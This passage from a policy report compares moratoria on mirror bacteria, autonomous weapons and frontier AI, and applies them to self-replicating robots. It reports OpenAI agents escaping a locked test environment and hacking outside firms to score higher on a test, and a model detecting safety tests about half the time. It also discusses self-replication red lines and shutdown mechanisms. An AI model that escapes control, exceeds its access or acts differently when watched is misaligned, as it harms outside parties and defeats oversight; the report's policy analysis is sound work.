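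The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium because they recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble attacking it too. It would find fewer usable nutrients, but this might not be much protection. A bacterium that divided only once a day would have a trillion descendants after 40 days if it had enough food and nothing killed it.

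This is the closest biological parallel to a foraging replicator, because it would copy itself using materials from the open environment and might escape natural checks. The moratorium Freitas proposed in 2000 would not have covered it, because he exempted purely biological organisms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in Science, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but had changed their minds. They estimated that the first one was at least ten years away and would need major investment. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. They also asked funders not to support such projects. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which could make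 useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria sets a much stricter condition for resuming work than the 1974 letter did. Berg and his colleagues were willing to resume once they could contain the bacteria, but the 2024 warning applies even to mirror bacteria with built-in containment. The stricter condition is reasonable because an escaped *E. coli* with some added DNA would still have faced ordinary immune systems and predators, whereas a mirror bacterium might face neither, so a single containment failure could be disastrous. By the same reasoning, making a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" may be an adequate safeguard if the machine would struggle outdoors anyway, but not if it would thrive there.

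RAND's *Mirror Life* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, rejecting the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear. The reasons, as summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, are that there may be few early warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Less than a year earlier, another RAND paper had recommended standards and a few narrow bans for robots. The two recommendations are compatible because people can usually recall a dangerous robot but might be unable to contain mirror life.

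The RAND strategy also considers who might build a mirror organism anyway, such as scientists who don't believe the warnings or think they can control the risk, or a government that wants a weapon. It recommends that the United States work with China from the start, on the grounds that a bloc of allies acting alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also favours openness, since the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work.

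The danger is still uncertain. KZ24 News reports that nobody has ever observed a mirror organism, and that British government science advisers think its reversed molecules might make it harder for immune systems to detect but also worse at infecting ordinary cells. Scientists could safely investigate some of this, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. But they have not said how much evidence would count as "compelling", so it isn't clear what would end the restraint.

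Support for a moratorium on creating mirror organisms grew during 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells could have catastrophic effects, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the problem. The US policy on high-risk research classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it can't receive federal funding. No treaty covers this work, and private funders and laboratories in other countries remain free to attempt it.

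Even some scientists who disagree about gain-of-function research agree about mirror bacteria. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson discusses a June 2026 paper by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, whom he calls fierce supporters of gain-of-function work. Their test for an experiment is whether it addresses a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. They conclude that creating mirror organisms fails this test. Wain-Hobson agrees, but thinks Fouchier and Kawaoka's gain-of-function experiments fail it too. Shared criteria therefore do little to resolve disputes when people disagree about the benefits. It was easier to agree about mirror bacteria because hardly anyone claims they would be useful.

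### Autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every country to stop testing, producing and using autonomous weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. He feared that the weapons would make it easier to go to war, that their use might violate the laws of war, and that nobody would be responsible when they killed the wrong people. No major military power accepted the pause.

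Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. At a conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others opposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and the conference only allowed discussions to continue, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Campaigners considered negotiating a ban outside the convention, as others had done for landmines and cluster bombs. Some diplomats replied that a ban would do little if the countries making the weapons did not join.

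Meanwhile, armies may have begun to use autonomous weapons. Reuters reported in 2021 that a group of UN experts had described a first attack by autonomous drones, in Libya. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a report by the Associated Press, says that activists know of a few such uses in conflict zones but that use isn't yet widespread. Even these few are hard to confirm, because public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in an attack. A moratorium would be difficult to enforce for the same reason, since an inspector looking at a drone can't necessarily tell whether someone approved its last strike.

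The campaign for binding rules intensified in 2026. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed for them in August, and in October 163 countries backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Ahead of the treaty's next review conference in November, government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The countries agreed instead to spend two more years working on an agreement, but have not yet decided its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees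 progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the UN had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Supporters of regulation no longer ask for what Heyns proposed. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The main military powers do not support even this more limited proposal.

A ban is possible under the consensus rule. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had adopted them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas several governments expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars.

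### The cases against the five conditions

| Condition for a justified pause | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Virus research funding, 2014 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss, large compared with the benefit | Feared at the time, but now looks unlikely | Possible, if an altered virus escaped | Plausible, with little benefit to set against it | Not usually, since armies could withdraw the weapons |
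| Useful learning during the pause | Yes, mainly about containment | Some, mainly about risks and how to review proposals | Yes, from mirror molecules | Little, since governments mostly discussed rules |
| No safer or cheaper way to learn | Only until containment improved | Disputed | Yes, since even a small trial might be disastrous | No, since armies could use test ranges |
| Enough compliance | Yes | Only for federal money, and disputed even there | So far, but nobody can build one yet | No |
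| An exit condition that someone could meet | Yes | Yes, but it required a policy, not a safety finding | Unclear, since nobody has defined "compelling" | Only if governments agreed on a framework |

The pause on recombinant DNA research had the best compliance of the four, even though the research turned out to be the least dangerous, so the strength of the case for stopping does not explain which moratoria worked. The pause differed from the proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons in how little people had to give up. The 1974 letter asked for a short delay to a few types of experiment, when the technology had no practical applications. Heyns asked governments to give up a whole class of weapons until their rivals agreed on rules.

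Mirror bacteria meet the first three conditions best, but the fourth remains largely untested, because it is easy to refrain from making them while nobody knows how. The test will come if a laboratory gets close to making them, or if a government wants them as a weapon.

### How much four cases can prove

Four cases are too few to show how often moratoria work. If the stops on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria count as successes and the other two as failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%, even if the four were a random sample of all proposed moratoria.

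These cases aren't a random sample either. Successful restraint is easy to overlook, because a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous project leaves little for historians to find. Berg's decision to put off his own experiments is well known only because of what he did next. But people also forget the calls for a pause that everyone ignored. These two biases skew the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

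How successful moratoria appear also depends on which cases are chosen. In 2015, prominent biologists urged their colleagues not to edit the genes of human embryos that would be born as children. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. The record would look much worse if this case replaced mirror bacteria. It also shows why compliance by nearly everyone is sometimes not enough. One scientist's defiance affected a few children, but a single foraging replicator or mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain.

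The moratoria that held involved small communities with little to gain from continuing the work. This suggests that a ban on foraging replicators could hold, since they have no obvious customers and hardly anyone is trying to build them. A pause on general-purpose robots seems much less likely to hold, because their makers expect large profits, governments want them for their armies and factories, and no single funder can cut off the money.

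Self-copying factories fall somewhere in between. Only a few researchers, such as Alex Ellery's team in Canada, are now working towards one, so a rule that every factory must depend on outside parts would do little to hinder their work. The rule would be much harder to introduce once companies had invested billions in factories that don't need outside parts.

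## Attempts to pause or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

The best-known recent calls for a moratorium concern AI software and hardly mention robots. But they show how companies and governments respond to a proposed pause when a lot of money is at stake. Some would also restrict robots indirectly, by restricting the AI that controls them.

### From six months to an open-ended ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the March 2023 letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't quickly agree to pause.

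No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. Britain and the United States did announce institutes for AI safety testing around the time of an international summit in November 2023. These were steps towards standards, and governments might have taken them without the letter.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a slowdown is worthwhile now because current models show in detail how AI can go wrong. His argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for institutions, since governments could have used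 a six-month pause in 2023 to set up their testing bodies sooner.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, notes that humans are still around three years after the letter. This is weak evidence against the signatories' concerns, which were about systems that nobody had built yet.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and control it, and strong public support for building it.

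Scientists could meet the first condition more easily than Bess's demand for complete certainty, because they can broadly agree while some doubt remains. But the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would judge it. Requiring public support makes more sense as an answer to the complaint that a few experts at Asilomar decided for everyone, since public support isn't evidence of safety.

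Neither text specifically covers robots. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped a company from training a model more powerful than GPT-4 to control its robots, but not from building the robots, or from building self-copying machines that ran on simpler software.

### Red lines on self-replication

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This applied to exact copies and to new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

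In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. They left governments to choose the limits but suggested several, including a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

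Both groups were writing about software copying itself, which researchers at Fudan University and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested. Whether their red lines would apply to a robot depends on what controls it. If a robot built a second robot and installed its own AI model in it, the first robot would have copied an AI system, and the red lines would presumably apply. A factory that ran on a fixed program might not count as AI. A foraging replicator no more intelligent than a bacterium certainly wouldn't, although it is the most dangerous of the four cases. The red lines also wouldn't apply to a large fleet running on one model (case C), because people build the robots and install the software.

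The exception for human approval also needs more care when the copies are physical, because a single approval could start a process that ends with a million factories. A rule for robots would have to state whether an approval covers one copy, one generation or a fixed number. The Beijing requirement for human assistance is much stricter than requiring approval alone. Applied to factories, it would come close to requiring that they always depend on people for some of their parts.

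### The companies' own proposals

In 2026 AI companies also began to call for a slowdown. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic admits that this figure overstates the gain in productivity. The company is concerned about "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people.

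Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most capable AI models. It expected to pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also thought that advances in robotics might quickly follow recursive self-improvement in AI, with costs falling similarly. If so, a pause would also delay more capable robots, though nobody proposed it for that reason.

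An accident soon made the idea more popular. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

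A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't mention robots or ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks it was clever not to ask for a slowdown, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. The request is closer to Sunstein's idea of paying for an option than to a moratorium.

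In September Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but the US and Chinese governments did not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Amodei set out possible legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

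- Developers of frontier AI would have to assess the risks when they start training a new model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit the models, and authorities could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
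- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that was too capable for the safety standards it met.

In this report's terms, these are safety standards backed by the power to stop a single product, as California stopped Cruise's driverless cars. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The legislation might also have no effect on a robot company whose models were well behind the frontier.

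The waiting period would be worth adopting for machines that replicate. A regulator could make every new factory wait three months before it started to copy itself, so that inspectors could examine it. Factories that would otherwise double in number every year would then double every 15 months, and 20 doublings would take 25 years instead of 20. Factories that would otherwise double every month would double every four months, and 20 doublings would take almost seven years instead of 20 months. A fixed wait therefore slows the fastest machines by the largest factor. As with other safeguards against copying errors, someone outside the machines should enforce it, such as the chip supplier.

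### A delay of six weeks

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a model. The company wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment (getting them to behave as intended). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

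The effect on the wider field is probably small, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It still argues that something changed, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors, where a false statement would be a legal risk. The criticism is a good reason to want outside evaluators, but it doesn't show that the delay is worthless, since Anthropic could learn something useful about its model in six weeks even if its competitors don't slow down.

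### Two models withdrawn by order

The US government had meanwhile shown that it could stop an AI model much more abruptly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Hahn writes in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the government cited national security and told the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

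This shows that a government can shut down a widely used model if a single company in its jurisdiction runs it. But Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems, so the withdrawal removed at most part of the danger. A model that people had downloaded to their own computers would also have been much harder to withdraw.

An executive order issued on 2 June had also set up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government confidential access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes a pause, warns that national security claims tend to strengthen the state at the expense of individual freedom. It cites the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon and its decades-long attempt to keep strong encryption from civilians.

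### The case for a long halt

Supporters of a long halt think delays of weeks are far too short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that companies are on course to build superintelligence without understanding how it works or having a reliable way to control it. Barnett and Scher don't think people can learn by trial and error, because they might never get another chance once such a system escaped control.

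Under the plan, governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. They would later use it to halt frontier AI until researchers had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. Governments could also use the Off Switch against terrorists or in an emergency, so it would be useful even to people who doubt that AI will escape control.

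Other proposals differ mainly in how long the restrictions would last. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that two American legislators, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

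Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's models and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. This considerably reduces what people would lose from a halt, though they could still miss out on a treatment that a more capable model might have found and today's models can't.

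### Rivals, inspections and exit conditions

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would keep developing AI. The Internet Governance Project argues that a pause would require every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that countries such as the United States, China and Russia don't trust one another enough. It also argues that nobody could enforce the agreement on a powerful country that broke it. Companies might all prefer to slow down together, but each can gain customers and researchers by continuing while the others wait. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

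The best reply is that a pause can be conditional, so that nobody has to stop alone. It also needn't include every firm, because only a handful can currently build frontier models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Amodei's worry about authoritarian countries is an argument against a one-sided pause, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. These replies show that an agreement could be worth joining, but Washington and Beijing's response in September suggests that they wouldn't join one at present.

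Voters could change that in democracies. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. That figure doesn't measure opinion about self-replicating robots, which people worried about chatbots or lost jobs may never have considered.

Even if governments agreed to stop AI development, each would have to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic concedes that companies could hide a training run far more easily than a country could hide a missile silo, and that the computers used for training also have many innocent uses. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that inspectors can't examine a model the way they examine a reactor.

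Inspectors could look at data centres. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so a large secret project would be hard to hide completely. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check what companies were doing from the inside, much as bank supervisors do. Mowshowitz complains that the evaluators haven't received everything that "employee-like access" seemed to promise, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Governments would presumably be even more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to a military project. So verification seems achievable for cooperative companies, but much less so for a country determined to cheat.

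Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asks what a pause would be for. Anthropic acknowledges in its call that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but doesn't specify any of them. Hahn is right that people should settle these questions before a pause begins. His objection is weaker against building the means to pause, since governments could agree on the exit conditions while engineers worked on the inspections. Amodei's fifth principle also includes a kind of exit condition, because a company could proceed once its model met the standard for its level of capability.

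The harder problem is finding a test that a dangerous model would fail. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that safety researchers were testing it. If a model behaves well only because it detects the test, passing is weak evidence that it is safe. As with the weak tests in the worked example, the result is a poor reason either to wait or to release the model. A pause would need to fund research into better tests.

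### Adapting instead of stopping

The other main objection is that society can adapt to advanced AI as it spreads. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. Their example is a new drug, which would still need years of clinical trials even if AI discovered it in a day. They want to reform institutions so that people benefit sooner, and to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

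They concede that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object to people who treat preserving the present as a goal in itself, and cite resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. This is a strong argument against pausing all autonomous robots, because Waymo's crash record suggests that such a pause could keep safer cars off the road.

Supporters of a halt reply that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons seem to favor the attacker. They also expect superintelligence to be able to overcome the obstacles that slow ordinary technology. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether society would have time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues are trying to measure how well AI can do open-ended research, which would help settle the disagreement.

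Whether a city can adapt gradually to robot failures depends on how those failures spread. It can change its rules and improve security if delivery robots block pavements or are occasionally hijacked, but it can't adapt gradually to foraging replicators whose number doubles every hour.

People who disagree about a halt may still agree on preparations for one. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend "low-regret" measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. For self-copying factories, sensible measures would include a register of copies and a tested way to cut off supplies.

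### Whether robot parts are easier to control than chips

The most practical way to enforce an AI pause is to control the supply of chips, because so few companies can make them. Governments can try to restrict robots the same way, since robots also need physical parts that most countries don't make. But restricting some of these parts would give governments much more control than restricting others.

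| Part | Who supplies it | How a maker could get around a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training frontier AI | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest circuits | Smuggling, existing stocks, computers rented abroad or less advanced chips |
| Computers inside robots | Many humanoid makers use Nvidia's, but Tesla designs its own | Chips made for phones or cars, or a radio link to a data centre |
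| Precision gearboxes | Nabtesco of Japan claims about 60% of the market for the joints of medium and large industrial robots | Newer Chinese suppliers, or joints that need less precise gears |
| Strong magnets for motors | China makes over 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets | Heavier motors with weaker magnets or none |
| Cameras and other sensors | Sony makes about half of the world's image sensors, but many other companies sell cameras | Almost any phone or car camera |

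Chip controls already have gaps. The Australian Institute of International Affairs points out that the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American controls, and concludes that the ability to make them had moved elsewhere. This seems too pessimistic about a pause, because making the thousands of top chips that a frontier model requires is much harder than making a chip good enough for a phone. The controls may still slow a country down.

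Magnets are the closest equivalent in robotics. When China began requiring export licences for some rare earths and magnets in April 2025, several foreign carmakers had to halt production lines within about two months, and Musk said the shortage had affected Tesla's humanoid robot. The gearbox shortage that Denain and Rivière expect could also limit production for a while, but sensors offer hardly any means of control.

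The governments that want a pause may not control the parts. The United States and its allies have most of the influence over advanced chips, while China has most of it over magnets and many other robot components. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for a humanoid like Tesla's would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Western companies could therefore build robots without China, but the parts would cost almost three times as much. The two sides could enforce a limit on large fleets quite effectively together, but if either tried it alone, the other would have a strong reason to develop its own suppliers.

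Cutting off the supply of parts would also hurt people who have nothing to do with robots, because cars and wind turbines use magnets, and many other products use cameras. Recording and investigating unusually large orders would be better than stopping sales.

Controls on parts work best against robots built in large numbers. A company can't secretly buy gearboxes for a million humanoids, but a laboratory building one experimental replicator might need only a few motors and an ordinary computer. If the replicator could make all its later parts from materials outdoors, controls on parts could stop it only before the first one was built. A self-copying factory on Earth (case B) is easier to police because it would need furnaces, machine tools and a steady supply of ore or metal, which an inspector would be much more likely to notice than a training run.

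### Stopping the AI that runs a fleet

In case C, a pause on training frontier models wouldn't pause the AI that controls the robots, because they could keep using the model they already had. The model's faults would remain, and factories could keep building robots that shared them.

Companies could also keep training new models for robots, because these can be much smaller than frontier models. OpenVLA, a robot-control model that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released in 2024, took 14 days to train on 64 chips. Including the training of its underlying language model, it required roughly 10²³ calculations, about a hundredth of the 10²⁵ at which European law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk. Newer robot models may need much more, but a pause that applied only above 10²⁵ could miss many of them.

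Stopping the model from running would be far more effective. If one company runs it in a data centre, a government could order a shutdown, as one did in June, and every robot would lose its controller at about the same time. If the model runs inside each robot, the order has to reach each robot, and an attacker who controlled the communication link could block it.

The robots also need a safe way to stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars got stuck at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, adding to the congestion. A robot that froze while lifting a patient could kill someone. Pausing the AI would be enough for case C only if the pause stopped the model from running, the command reached every robot by a route that an attacker couldn't easily block, and each robot had a simple way to make itself safe without the model.
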